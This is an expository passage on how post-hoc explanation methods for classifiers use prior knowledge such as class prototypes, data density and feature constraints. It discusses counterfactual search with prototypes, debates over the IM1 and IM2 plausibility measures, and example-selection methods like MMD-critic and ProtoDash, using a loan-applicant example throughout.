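# Forms of prior knowledge in explanations of machine-learning models: class prototypes, data distributions and knowledge about features

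## What prior knowledge is and where it enters an explanation

A classifier is a function, learned from past cases, that assigns each new case to a class. In lending, a case is an application written as a list of numbers, called features, and the classes are "approved" and "refused". Many classifiers, such as neural networks and random forests (large collections of decision trees), are so complicated that nobody can tell from inspecting them why they assigned a particular case to its class. A post-hoc explanation is an account of such a prediction, produced after training without changing the model.

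Prior knowledge is information that an explanation method uses in addition to the model and the input. For a model that screens applicants, it could be what a typical approved applicant looks like, which applicants are common, or which features an applicant can change. Many methods use no such information. Prior knowledge tends to make an explanation easier to accept, but it is harder to determine whether it also makes the explanation more informative about the model.

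### A refused loan, explained three ways

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant aged 32 with a yearly income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000. The bank's model computes a score for her, compares it with a threshold, and refuses the loan.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that the model classifies differently. Here it is the same woman with a balance of $14,000. *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives the usual formal statement for credit decisions. The classifier H returns −1 for the refused application x. Among the changes a for which H(x + a) = +1, the method looks for the one with the smallest penalty for moving from x to x + a. If the penalty is plain distance,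 the method returns the nearest approved point, whatever that point is.

A feature attribution is a list of numbers that measure how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Suppose the average applicant scores 0.60, this one scores 0.40 and the threshold is 0.50. An attribution might divide the gap of −0.20 into −0.18 for the balance, −0.05 for age and +0.03 for income. SHAP is a widely used method that produces attributions of this kind.

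A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one, often only near a single input. Here it could be the rule "refuse if the balance is under $14,000 and the age is over 27". Surrogates must be small to be useful, but a small one may imitate the original poorly.

The age condition in that rule illustrates the first problem that arises without added knowledge. If the model would approve this woman at 27, and five years count as a smaller step than $10,000, the nearest approved applicant is the same woman five years younger. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) measured how often this happens. For 18 of 500 people (3.6%), the counterfactual that changed the fewest features required a lower age. After the researchers forbade any decrease in age, those 18 still had counterfactuals that changed equally few features, five of them through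 work class and four through education level. When they measured distance by the size of the changes instead, forbidding a decrease in age moved the nearest counterfactual significantly further away.

The other common failure is a counterfactual unlike anyone in the data. The model might approve our applicant at an income of $300,000 with her balance still at $4,000, but its training data included almost no such people, so its prediction is close to a guess. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) traces the problem to classifiers that overfit their training data or generalise too far beyond them. A method with no knowledge of the data cannot distinguish sparse regions of the data from well-populated ones.

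### Plausible and faithful

Data density at a point is how common nearby inputs are in the population the data come from. One popular measure is the Local Outlier Factor (LOF), which compares how tightly the data are packed around a point with how tightly they are packed around its neighbours. A value near 1 is ordinary, and a value well above 1 indicates an outlier. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) and *ElliCE* (2026) both use LOF to assess whether a counterfactual is realistic.

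Plausibility is how well an explanation's example fits the data distribution or a set of stated rules, and these two measures can disagree. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) calls a counterfactual plausible if it respects constraints on reality, such as not lowering a person's age. In the loan example, the 27-year-old version of the applicant breaks that rule but passes a density test, since it probably resembles many real people. The version with an income of $300,000 breaks no rule but fails the density test. A claim that a method gives "plausible" counterfactuals therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

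Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes or has learned, and adding prior knowledge can reduce it. If the model would approve the applicant at 27, "become younger" is a true statement about the model, and one that a regulator might care a good deal about, even though it is useless as advice. A method that is not allowed to change age suggests changing her balance instead, so the applicant never learns that her age counted against her. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019) concluded that there was no satisfying way to make post-hoc explanations faithful both to the classifier and to the real data.

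Faithfulness is difficult to check because, as Beckh, Müller and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge*, checking it requires knowing how the model reaches its decisions, which is what the explanation is supposed to uncover. An explanation that users find clear may still be wrong. People also infer more from a counterfactual than it supports, even when it is sensible and formally correct. The applicant described by Günther and colleagues plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and that any balance above $14,000 will also be enough. Neither assumption follows from the counterfactual she received.

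### Three forms of knowledge

*Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations* (Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues, 2022) gives three examples of the forms prior knowledge can take: class prototypes, the distribution of the data, and knowledge about features.

A class prototype is a point or example that represents a class. In the loan example, it could be the average of all approved applicants or one typical, real applicant who was approved, and the method then steers counterfactuals towards it. Averaging raw features works badly for some data (the average of many photographs is a blur), so methods often compute prototypes from the output of an encoder, which turns each input into a shorter list of numbers. The space of these lists is called the latent space. An autoencoder joins an encoder to a decoder and is trained to reproduce its input. It reproduces unfamiliar inputs badly, so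 a large error is a rough warning that an input is unusual.

In the loan example, knowledge of the data distribution is an estimate of which combinations of age, income and balance are common among applicants. A method can use this estimate to keep a counterfactual within the common combinations or, as FACE does, to look for a route to approval that passes through them.

Feature knowledge is about the columns of a data table rather than the people in its rows. For example, an applicant can raise her balance but cannot lower her age. A feature is actionable if the person concerned can change it, and recourse is a person's ability to obtain a different decision from a fixed model by changing actionable features. Jeyasothy and colleagues distinguish knowledge about individual features from knowledge about how features change together, such as the fact that more schooling goes with a higher age.

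Some knowledge fits this division only loosely. In *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge*, Bensalem, Djelil and colleagues (2026) let the recipient supply a vocabulary, in which words such as "low" and "medium" cover ranges of a feature. The recipient would not notice a counterfactual change to a balance that stays within the "low" range. The vocabulary is attached to features, but it describes how the recipient perceives their values, not whether the example is plausible.

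### How knowledge enters the computation

Jeyasothy and colleagues propose one formula for all these cases. Write e for a candidate explanation and E for the prior knowledge. The method returns

argmin over e of agg( penalty(e), incompatibility(e, E) )

that is, the candidate with the lowest combined cost. The penalty is what the method would minimise anyway: the distance from the applicant for a counterfactual, or the mismatch with the model's predictions for a surrogate. The incompatibility term grows as the candidate departs from the knowledge. The aggregation function, agg, combines the two numbers into one.

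An invented example shows how much the choice of agg matters. One unit is ten years of age, $25,000 of income or $12,500 of balance, and the penalty is the squared change in those units. The prior knowledge is that nobody gets younger, so incompatibility is 1 for a candidate that lowers age and 0 otherwise. The weighted sums multiply the incompatibility by a number λ.

| Candidate | Penalty | Incompatibility | Sum, λ = 0.2 | Sum, λ = 1 | Larger of the two | Smaller of the two |
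|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 27 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Balance $14,000 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Income $300,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

With λ at 0.2, the method still recommends being 27, and it recommends the balance only when λ exceeds 0.39. Taking the larger of the two numbers also favours the balance, since a candidate then needs both numbers to be low. Taking the smaller is a poor choice here because every candidate consistent with the knowledge scores zero, however far away it is, so an income of $300,000 ties with a balance of $14,000.

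The weighted sum gives a soft constraint, which penalizes candidates that violate the knowledge, whereas a hard constraint excludes them. Jeyasothy and colleagues show that the formula also covers hard constraints by rewriting a method of Ustun and co-authors that permits only changes from a fixed set of actions. Any change outside the set receives an arbitrarily large penalty, so it is never chosen over an allowed one. A hard constraint guarantees that nobody is advised to "become younger", but it may leave no counterfactual. A soft constraint keeps more candidates available, but how reliably it prevents such advice depends on λ.

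Researchers do not use "hard" and "soft" consistently. Markou and colleagues call constraints "hard" if a domain expert states them and "soft" if an algorithm infers them from the data. Both enter their objective as penalties, so both are soft by the definitions above.

How incompatibility should be measured also depends on what the explanation is for, so the same prior knowledge can lead to different choices of explanation. Suppose the applicant thinks about her loan in terms of income and balance, so that E contains those two features, and two surrogates are available, one using income and balance and the other using only age. If the explanation should use terms she already knows, incompatibility can be the number of features in the surrogate that are outside E, which is 0 for the income and balance surrogate and 1 for the age surrogate. If the explanation should tell her something new,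 incompatibility can be the number of features in the surrogate that are in E, and the scores become 2 and 0. The age surrogate then has the lower incompatibility, although E has not changed.

In the earlier work that Jeyasothy and colleagues review, knowledge acts on the computation in three ways:

- It can narrow the search, as the allowed actions of Ustun and co-authors do. *ElliCE* narrows it by discarding forbidden candidates in advance, by blocking any adjustment to a fixed feature, or by moving a value that has left its permitted range back inside. In its example from a German credit dataset, leaving age, gender and foreign-worker status untouched required larger changes elsewhere.
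- It can add a cost. Mahajan and co-authors do this for counterfactuals that break a causal relation, such as a larger budget together with a lower salary.
- It can reweight a calculation. Frye and co-authors use the direction of cause and effect to change the weights behind a feature attribution, where there may be no list of candidates to search.

Reweighting fits the general formula least well, because the knowledge is part of the calculation and not a separate term. The 2022 paper rewrites only the method of Ustun and co-authors in its own notation and builds one new method on the formula, KICE, for counterfactuals. Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2023) added another, for surrogates, in *A General Framework for Personalising Post Hoc Explanations through User Knowledge Integration*. The claim that the formula suits every type of explanation is therefore well supported for two of the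 three types used here.

### Where the knowledge comes from and how people write it down

Each form of prior knowledge tends to come from a particular source. Prototypes and densities usually come from a data sample, while feature knowledge usually comes from an expert or from the person receiving the explanation. But feature knowledge can also come from data. Markou and colleagues obtain relations between features by running a causal discovery algorithm, which tests which features are statistically independent of one another. In their experiments, Jeyasothy and colleagues trained a shallow decision tree and used the features that appeared in it as the "user knowledge", without involving a user.

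The source of prior knowledge matters because knowledge computed from a sample has the sample's gaps. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* gives the example of a model that includes ethnicity, where density may be higher for the ethnic majority and explanations may therefore be worse for minorities. It also notes that density can only help verify that a counterfactual could be some observed person, which doesn't show that a particular applicant could reach that state. An expert's rule can supply what the sample lacks, but it can also be wrong, and the error can't be detected from the formula.

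Beckh and colleagues sort the field by how prior knowledge is represented: knowledge graphs, logic rules, algebraic equations, probabilistic relations or human feedback. Their survey also covers knowledge built into the model during training, which changes the model and so falls outside post-hoc explanation. As of 2021, they listed ten papers that add knowledge to the explanation method, of which seven use human feedback, two use equations and one uses logic rules. None of the ten uses knowledge graphs, which were common in training.

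Classifying prior knowledge by notation does not show what the knowledge is about or how it affects the explanation. For example, the table puts two papers in the same cell, under equations, although one narrows the search by restricting features to permitted ranges and the other, by Mahajan and co-authors, adds a causal penalty. Prototypes have no row in the table. They may not count as prior knowledge, because the survey builds on a definition of informed learning that requires such knowledge to come from a source independent of the data, and a prototype that averages the bank's own approved customers is computed from the data.

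The division by Jeyasothy and colleagues separates these but obscures other differences. "Feature knowledge" includes both a causal graph that specialists spent months checking and a box that an applicant ticked to say she cannot move house. The label doesn't show how much work went into either or who could correct it.

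## Class prototypes as targets for counterfactuals

A counterfactual can resemble the data as a whole without resembling the class it is meant to belong to. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, give the example of a house that a model values below £500,000. Adding only bedrooms raises the valuation above that figure. Because just one feature differs, the new house is still fairly close to the houses in the data. But it has the floor area of a cheaper house, so it doesn't look like the houses valued above £500,000.

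Dhurandhar and co-authors had already added a penalty for inputs that an autoencoder reproduces badly. But if one autoencoder is trained on every class, the penalty doesn't favour an expensive-looking house over a cheap-looking one, because the training data contains many of both. Van Looveren and Klaise added a term that pulls the counterfactual towards a prototype of the target class.

### The search, step by step

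The method needs the model, the input x0, a sample of training cases (without labels) and an encoder, written ENC.

1. Run the model on the sample and on x0. Every case takes the class that the model predicts for it. Call the class of x0 t0.
2. Encode x0 and every case in the sample.
3. For each class i other than t0, sort the encodings by their distance from ENC(x0) and average the K nearest. The result is the prototype, proto_i = (1/K) Σ ENC(x_k), where the sum runs over those K cases.
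4. Pick the class j whose prototype is nearest to ENC(x0).
5. Search for the change δ that minimises the loss below, so that x0 + δ is the counterfactual.

The full loss is

L = c·L_pred + β·‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + L_AE + L_proto

L_pred is the probability that the model gives to the original class minus the highest probability it gives to any other class. It falls as the candidate approaches the boundary between classes, and a floor at −κ removes any reward for going far beyond it. The next two terms keep the change small. ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes, and it makes the result sparse, which means that few features change at all. L_AE is the optional autoencoder penalty. The new term is

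L_proto = θ·‖ENC(x0 + δ) − proto_j‖₂²

which is the squared distance, in latent space, between the candidate and the prototype, multiplied by a weight θ. In the general formula of Jeyasothy and colleagues, this is an incompatibility term that acts as a soft constraint.

The search moves toward the prototype. The method returns the candidate with the smallest β·‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² among those it tried that the model assigns to a new class. The search may therefore stop well short of the prototype if the model's prediction changes early.

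Computing distances requires numerical values, but a feature such as education is categorical. Van Looveren and Klaise assign each category a number, using either the model's predictions for each category or how the other features vary across categories. On census data, the second method put the levels of education in a common-sense order.

### Doing without the prediction term

In the usual search, only L_pred pushes a candidate out of its original class. The search follows the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each feature. Anyone with access to a neural network's internals can compute the gradient directly, but someone who can only submit inputs and read predictions has to estimate it by moving each feature slightly up and slightly down and calling the model both times. A 28×28-pixel image has 784 features, so a single step takes 1,568 calls.

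The prototype term makes L_pred unnecessary. It pulls the candidate towards cases that the model already assigns to class j, and its gradient depends on the encoder, not on the model. The search then needs only one model call per step, to check whether the predicted class has changed. Van Looveren and Klaise timed 100 steps on digit images, with the model available only through its predictions. The search took 54.64 seconds with L_pred and no prototype, and 0.53 seconds with the prototype and no L_pred.

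This saving makes the explanations less faithful to the model. Without L_pred, the model affects the result only through the labels in step 1 and the check at each step. Suppose two banks have different models that assign the same classes to the sample and to our loan applicant. Both models yield the same prototypes, and the search tries the same candidates in the same order. The two explanations can differ only in which candidate the search returns. If income and balance rise together along that path, they do so because approved and refused applicants differ in both, and one of the models might ignore income.

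### k-d trees in place of an encoder

Training an encoder may not be worthwhile for data with few features, so Van Looveren and Klaise also build a k-d tree, an index for finding near neighbours quickly, for each class. They look up the k-th nearest case to x0 in each class other than t0 and use the closest of these as the prototype. The loss term is then θ·‖x0 + δ − proto_j‖₂², with distance measured in the original features.

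The change is larger than it looks, because k is the rank of a single chosen case, whereas K is the number of cases averaged. The k-d tree prototype is therefore always a real case, which has advantages and problems discussed in the next section. The k-th nearest case to x0 is likely to lie on the edge of the class that faces x0. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025), which builds counterfactual heart traces from real patients, nevertheless describes these prototypes as medoids, the most central members of their classes.

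### Two measures of plausibility

To test whether prototypes helped, Van Looveren and Klaise introduced two measures, IM1 and IM2, both built from autoencoders. Let AE_i be an autoencoder trained only on the counterfactual's class, AE_t0 one trained only on the original class, and AE one trained on everything. With x′ for the counterfactual and ε for a small constant that prevents division by zero,

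IM1 = ‖x′ − AE_i(x′)‖₂² / (‖x′ − AE_t0(x′)‖₂² + ε)

IM2 = ‖AE_i(x′) − AE(x′)‖₂² / (‖x′‖₁ + ε)

IM1 is below 1 when the autoencoder for the new class reconstructs the counterfactual with less error than the one for the old class. IM2 is low when the new class's autoencoder and the general one produce similar reconstructions. In one illustration, a sparse change to an image of a 5 made the model classify it as a 3, although it still looked like a 5, and its IM1 was 1.81. With the prototype term, the search produced a recognisable 6 with an IM1 of 1.04.

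Both measure plausibility. Their formulas use the model only to determine which two classes are compared, so a good score is not evidence that the explanation is faithful.

### Experiments on digits and tumour cells

The larger experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Van Looveren and Klaise drew 50 test images of each digit and ran each with three random seeds, which gave 1,500 counterfactuals for each of six versions of the loss. K was 5. Every version included the two terms for the size of the change.

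| Other terms in the loss | Time (s) | Gradient steps | IM1 | IM2 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 13.06 | 5,158 | 1.56 | 1.65 |
| Prediction, autoencoder | 8.40 | 2,380 | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| Prediction, prototype | 3.06 | 835 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Prediction, autoencoder, prototype | 2.31 | 497 | 1.21 | 1.26 |
| Prototype | 1.93 | 777 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Autoencoder, prototype | 4.01 | 1,116 | 1.19 | 1.27 |

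Adding the prototype to the plain search cut the time by 77% and IM1 by 26%. The autoencoder penalty alone reduced both by less, and adding it to a loss that already had a prototype made IM1 slightly worse. Much of the time was saved on setting the weight c, because without a prototype the search spent most of its time finding a value that changed the prediction without changing the whole image.

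The mean IM1 was above 1 in every row. By this measure, the average counterfactual was still no closer to its new class than to its old one, although a few large ratios can raise the mean.

The researchers also compared the counterfactuals assigned to each digit with real images of that digit, using a statistical test that does not rely on IM1 or IM2. Where the samples were reasonably large, most rejections were of the two versions without a prototype. The search with the autoencoder penalty and no prototype to guide it produced 5,377 counterfactuals, of which 2,819 were eights and only 8 were ones. With the prediction and prototype terms, 606 of 5,206 were eights.

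The second experiment used the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which contain 30 measurements of cell nuclei for each of 569 tumours, labelled malignant or benign. The prototypes came from k-d trees. Adding them reduced the time from 2.68 to 0.35 seconds and IM1 from 2.07 to 0.94, and also removing L_pred lowered IM1 to 0.88. These are averages over only 19 test cases, each run with five seeds.

In both experiments the plain search gave the sparsest counterfactuals. The prototype versions are less sparse partly by design. The tumour data record a mean, an error and a worst value for each of ten attributes such as radius, and the prototype versions tended to change several values of the same attribute together. If the worst radius rises, the mean radius should usually rise too, so a counterfactual that changes only one of them is sparse but odd. For a loan applicant, though, each extra change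 is one more thing to do, and the prototype term does not show which changes were needed to alter the model's prediction and which only make the example look typical.

### Objections to IM1 and IM2

Schut, Key and colleagues (2021) tested both measures in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*. They trained the autoencoders on MNIST, then compared the scores of MNIST digits from the target class with those of random images from a different dataset, EMNIST. IM1 separated the two groups, but IM2 did not differ significantly between them, so they stopped using IM2.

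They also failed to reproduce the breast cancer result. With the published code and 100 test cases, the prototype method had an IM1 of 2.81 instead of the original 0.94, and repeating the run with 19 cases did not reproduce the original figure either. An adversarial attack, which searches for the smallest change that flips a prediction, regardless of realism, scored 1.06 on the same data. On MNIST, the attack scored 1.11 and the prototype method 1.12, although the prototype method changed the images about three times as much.

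Some of this gap may come from the set-up. For MNIST, Schut and colleagues picked the target class at random from a list of suitable digits, which is harder than moving to the nearest class. They also set K to 1, following the software's documentation, whereas the original experiment used 5. And they were comparing the method with one of their own. None of this explains the results on the tumour data, which have only two classes and for which they tried to match the original settings. The IM1 of 0.94 is best treated as unconfirmed.

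Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) give the fullest criticism in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*. They found that an almost black image had a better IM2 than a legible 8, presumably because an image with little in it is easy to reconstruct. They also found that scores depend on how the pixels are scaled. A method based on a generative model had a better IM2 than the prototype method when both used the same scaling, but the order reversed when the generative method was scored on pixels from 0 to 1 and the prototype method on pixels from −0.5 to 0.5. Published papers scale pixels differently, so their IM2 values cannot be compared.

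Their most telling results come from CelebA-HQ, a set of face photographs, where each method had to change the model's prediction of whether a person wore makeup. Besides IM1 and IM2, they report an oracle score, the share of counterfactuals that a separately trained classifier assigns to the same class as the model. They also report a version of the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones.

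| Method | IM1 | IM2 × 100 | FID | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient search | 0.98 | 0.47 | 206 | 83% |
| Prototype method | 0.99 | 0.52 | 484 | 33% |
| Generative model | 1.03 | 0.53 | 98 | 90% |

Lower is better in every column except the last. The generative model's faces looked the most realistic, and they also scored best on FID and the oracle measure. IM1 and IM2 scores barely differ between methods and, if anything, are worst for the generative model. The prototype method did worse than the plain search on the two measures that matched visual realism, although it was meant to do better. However, Hvilshøj and colleagues ran the prototype method with default settings, and the generative method explained a different kind of classifier, so the table is more useful for judging the measures than for comparing the methods.

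Labaien, de Carlos and Zugasti (2021), in *DA-DGCEX*, disagree with Schut and colleagues about which measure fails, IM1 or IM2. In their examples, unrealistic digits from the prototype method have a much lower IM1 than clearer digits from their own method, while IM2 ranks the same images correctly.

Most of these problems do not undermine the original MNIST comparison, which used the same autoencoders and scaling throughout and averaged over 1,500 images. Hvilshøj and colleagues found that IM1 worked reasonably well for averages on MNIST. Comparisons between papers, or on data much more complex than digits, need another measure.

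### When the average resembles no member

Suppose the applicants a model approves form two tight groups of 50. In suitable units of income and savings, one group is at (2, 0), with high income and low savings, and the other is at (0, 2), with low income and high savings. A refused applicant is at (0, 0), the encoder leaves the coordinates unchanged, and K is 100, so the prototype is the average of all the approved applicants. That average is (1, 1), where there are no applicants. With θ at 100 and no prediction term, the loss is smallest at about (0.99, 0.99), and the search moves along the diagonal towards that point.

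If the model approves anyone whose coordinates sum to more than 1.5, the search returns a point just past (0.75, 0.75). This is the approved point nearest to the applicant, so a search without a prototype would also have found it. It is also far from both groups, so the prior knowledge has not helped here. If the model instead approves only people within a distance of 1 of either group's centre, no point on the diagonal qualifies, and the search fails even though 100 approved applicants were available as examples.

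With three or more classes, an average of this kind can also distort the choice of target in step 4. The prototype at (1, 1) is 1.41 from the applicant, but the nearest actual member of its class is about 2 away. If all members of a third class were around (−1.6, 0), that class would not be chosen as the target, even though its members are closer to the applicant.

A smaller K often helps. For an applicant at (0.5, 0), the 50 nearest approved cases are all in the group at (2, 0), so any K up to 50 puts the prototype there. For the applicant at (0, 0), a smaller K may not help, because her five nearest approved cases could be three from one group and two from the other, with an average of (1.2, 0.8). Only K = 1 or the k-d tree version guarantees that the prototype matches an actual case.

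But when K is small, the prototype may be ambiguous, because the nearest cases that the model assigns to another class are likely to be close to the boundary, where examples are often ambiguous. Van Looveren and Klaise tried K at 2, 5, 20 and the whole class on MNIST. IM1 and IM2 improved at first, as the prototype included cases further from the boundary, and worsened when it included the whole class, some of whose members resemble other digits. On the tumour data, values of k from 1 to 10 all worked well. I expect the best value to depend on how many groups a class contains, which is usually unknown.

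### What the encoder and the labels contribute

The prototype and the distances to it exist only in the latent space, so what counts as similar depends on the encoder. An autoencoder's encoder learns to keep the information needed to reconstruct the input, but the model being explained may rely on other information.

Counterfactuals found with class prototypes can change features that are irrelevant to the label, as tests on the artificial dataset FakeMNIST show. The dataset consists of MNIST digits with random new labels, each marked in ten pixels in the top left corner. The digit carries no information about the label, so a counterfactual only needs to change the corner. When Hvilshøj and colleagues ran the prototype method on these images, it altered the digits as well. By their combined measure of distance, its changes were about four times the size of those from a plain gradient search.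 This is probably because the digit fills most of the image and so dominates the encoding. The nearest examples of the target class then contain arbitrary digits, and the search moves towards those digits as well as the corner marks.

The plain search also altered the digits, though it changed them less in total, so the prototype can't be the whole cause. The classifier may also have learned to respond to some of those pixels, in which case changing them was partly faithful to the classifier. Still, a bank customer who received the equivalent explanation would see a realistic example in which most of the differences were irrelevant to the decision.

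The labels, by contrast, tie the prototype to the model, because step 1 uses the model's predictions. The prototype of "approved" therefore summarises the people this model approves, including any it approves by mistake. If the model wrongly favours applicants from one region, they enter the average and the counterfactual may move towards that region. This is an advantage of the method, since a prototype based on true repayment records would summarise good borrowers and hide the error. However, an applicant can't rely on the prototype to describe a creditworthy person.

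### Later uses of class prototypes

Duong, Li and Xu (2021), in *Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models*, kept the prototype term almost unchanged and added a term for causal relations between features. They replaced the weighted sum with a genetic algorithm that searches for good compromises between the terms, so they didn't need to choose θ and the other weights by hand.

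Speed has become a weaker argument for the prototype method. Labaien and colleagues trained a network to produce counterfactuals directly, without a search for each new input. It took 0.14 seconds per image, compared with 17.40 for the prototype method, with almost the same mean IM1 (1.21 and 1.20). These times don't include training the network.

Recent methods still use class prototypes, but often for a different purpose. *GenFacts* (2025), which explains time-series classifiers, initially used a prototype term but later dropped it. The search now starts at the mean of the k nearest encodings from the target class, and a separate term pulls it back towards the original input. The paper reports more successes and faster convergence. The prediction term stays in the loss, so the model still influences the direction of the search. The two-group problem remains, because a search that starts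 at (1, 1) starts where there are no data.

*Play Like Champions* (2026) still uses the prototype as a target. It encodes a losing example and moves the encoding in a straight line through latent space towards either the mean of all winning encodings or a local winning target computed from nearest neighbours. This is another form of the choice between a large and a small K. The path does not depend on how common the points along it are.

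Learning several prototypes for each class addresses the two-group problem more directly. *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (2025) trains an autoencoder to have several cluster centres per class in its latent space, each of which decodes to a recognisable member of that class. In the loan example, if training finds the right groups, the method could place one centre at each group and offer the applicant two counterfactuals, one that changes income and one that changes savings.

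*Counterfactual Transition Graphs* (2026) also uses several prototypes per class, but takes them from the encoder inside the classifier being explained, which avoids the mismatch seen on FakeMNIST. It selects the real examples closest to the class mean and uses them to measure how hard it is to get from one class to another. If a class has two groups, though, the examples closest to its mean are atypical ones that lie between the groups. *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025) instead aims to rebuild a classifier. Its prototypes are Wasserstein barycentres, which are averages of whole distributions instead of single points, and it computes them under constraints from counterfactuals.

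Other new work uses no class prototype. *CounterFlow* (2026) trains a generator on pairs of images from different classes, matched as nearest neighbours in an autoencoder's latent space. Once trained, the generator needs only the input and the target class. The knowledge of what each class looks like is spread through the generator's weights, so nobody can inspect it as they could a prototype.

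## Real cases and example sets as knowledge of a class

The average of a class may resemble none of its members, as happened with the two groups of approved applicants. A real case avoids this problem because it describes a person who exists. Deciding which cases to use is difficult, and the answer depends on who or what chooses them.

### Examples that match the data

*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) introduced MMD-critic, which summarises a dataset with real cases. It first picks prototypes, which together resemble the whole dataset, and then criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly.

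To compare prototypes with data, the method needs a kernel k(x, y), a function that is large when two cases are alike. For n data points x and m prototypes z, the squared maximum mean discrepancy is

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(x_i, x_j) − (2/nm) Σ k(x_i, z_j) + (1/m²) Σ k(z_i, z_j)

where each sum runs over all pairs. The first term depends only on the data. The second lowers the total when the prototypes resemble the data, and the third raises it when they resemble one another, so a good set is both typical and spread out. Trying every possible set would take too long, so MMD-critic adds one prototype at a time, always the one that leaves MMD² lowest.

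Suppose a model approves six applicants, whose balances are in the table below. Let the kernel be 1 for equal balances, 0.5 for balances $1,000 apart and 0 for balances at least $2,000 apart.

| Balance | MMD² as the only prototype | MMD² when added to $15,000 | f, with prototypes $15,000 and $26,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14,000 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0 |
| $15,000 | 0.58 | – | −0.17 |
| $16,000 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0 |
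| $26,000 | 0.75 | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| $27,000 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0 |
| $40,000 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The method first picks the applicant with $15,000, because she has a close neighbour on each side. In the next round, her neighbours score badly because they add little new. The applicants with $26,000 and $27,000 tie, and we assume the method picks the one with $26,000.

The last column gives the witness function f(x), which is the average similarity of x to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. MMD-critic looks for criticisms among the remaining points where f is furthest from zero, and an extra term favours criticisms that differ from one another. Here the criticism is the applicant with $40,000.

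Jitkrittum (2017), in journal-club slides of the same title, gives conditions that guarantee this greedy search at least 63% of the best possible score (a constant minus MMD²). One condition is that the similarity between any two different points stays below a limit, which is 1/273 for six points and about one billionth for 1,000. Few useful kernels will have the guarantee, because under a kernel that narrow, every case counts as unlike every other. The conditions are not necessary, however, so the search may still work well without them.

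The original paper also reports a pilot study, which Jitkrittum reproduces. Four men saw six groups of animals, such as kinds of fox, and had to assign a new photograph to one of the groups. Each answered 21 questions, three of them for practice.

| What participants saw of each group | Accuracy | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
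| A random sample of the same size | 55% | 1.31 |
| All the images | 56% | 1.86 |

Chosen examples did better than random ones, but the evidence for adding criticisms is weak. Criticisms raised accuracy by 12.5 points, with standard deviations of 20 and 41 points, and made people slower. A later test with crowd workers supports the general approach. In *Comparative Document Summarisation via Classification*, workers classified articles 7% more accurately on average with summaries from an MMD-based method than with any alternative, although that method used gradient-based optimisation instead of the greedy search.

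Both studies tested whether people could learn what the groups looked like, not whether they understood a model, and the MMD formula doesn't include a model. A bank can use MMD-critic to describe its model's decisions by running it on the applicants the model approves, as in the table above. The result shows whom the model approves but not which features mattered. *Knowledge-based XAI through CBR* (Weber, Shrestha and Johs, 2021) calls this lack of attribution the core problem of example-based methods.

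### Weighted examples

In the loan example, MMD-critic's third prototype would be the applicant with $40,000. All prototypes count equally, so this unusual applicant would stand for a third of the class. *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) gives each prototype j a weight w_j of at least zero and chooses the weights that minimise MMD². For the same three people, the weights are 0.33, 0.25 and 0.17, roughly in proportion to the groups of three, two and one that they represent, and MMD² falls from 0.083 to 0.049.

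ProtoDash also picks prototypes faster than a full greedy search, which recomputes the best weights for every candidate. For each candidate, ProtoDash takes its average similarity to the data and subtracts its weighted similarity to the prototypes chosen so far. It then picks the candidate with the largest difference, which the current set covers worst. Once $15,000 and $26,000 have been chosen, the difference is 0.17 for $40,000, 0.125 for $27,000 and 0.08 for $14,000 and $16,000. On data from a large retailer, ProtoDash ran over three times faster than the full search with almost the same accuracy. Its guarantee holds for any symmetric positive definite kernel, but the strength of the guarantee depends on the kernel and the data.

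Prototypes can also come from a different dataset than the one they represent. Gurumoorthy and colleagues searched the retailer's regular customers for those who best represented members of its loyalty scheme. Of the 100 with the highest weights, 83 joined the scheme the following year. This is good evidence that the selection finds cases that resemble a target group, but we learn little from it about explanation, because the prototypes were used to train a better predictor.

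### The nearest real case with a different outcome

A single real case can serve as a counterfactual. In case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves new problems by reusing similar past ones, the closest case with a different outcome is called the nearest unlike neighbour. The applicant sees this case itself, whereas the similar k-d tree prototypes of Van Looveren and Klaise only guide the search for a counterfactual.

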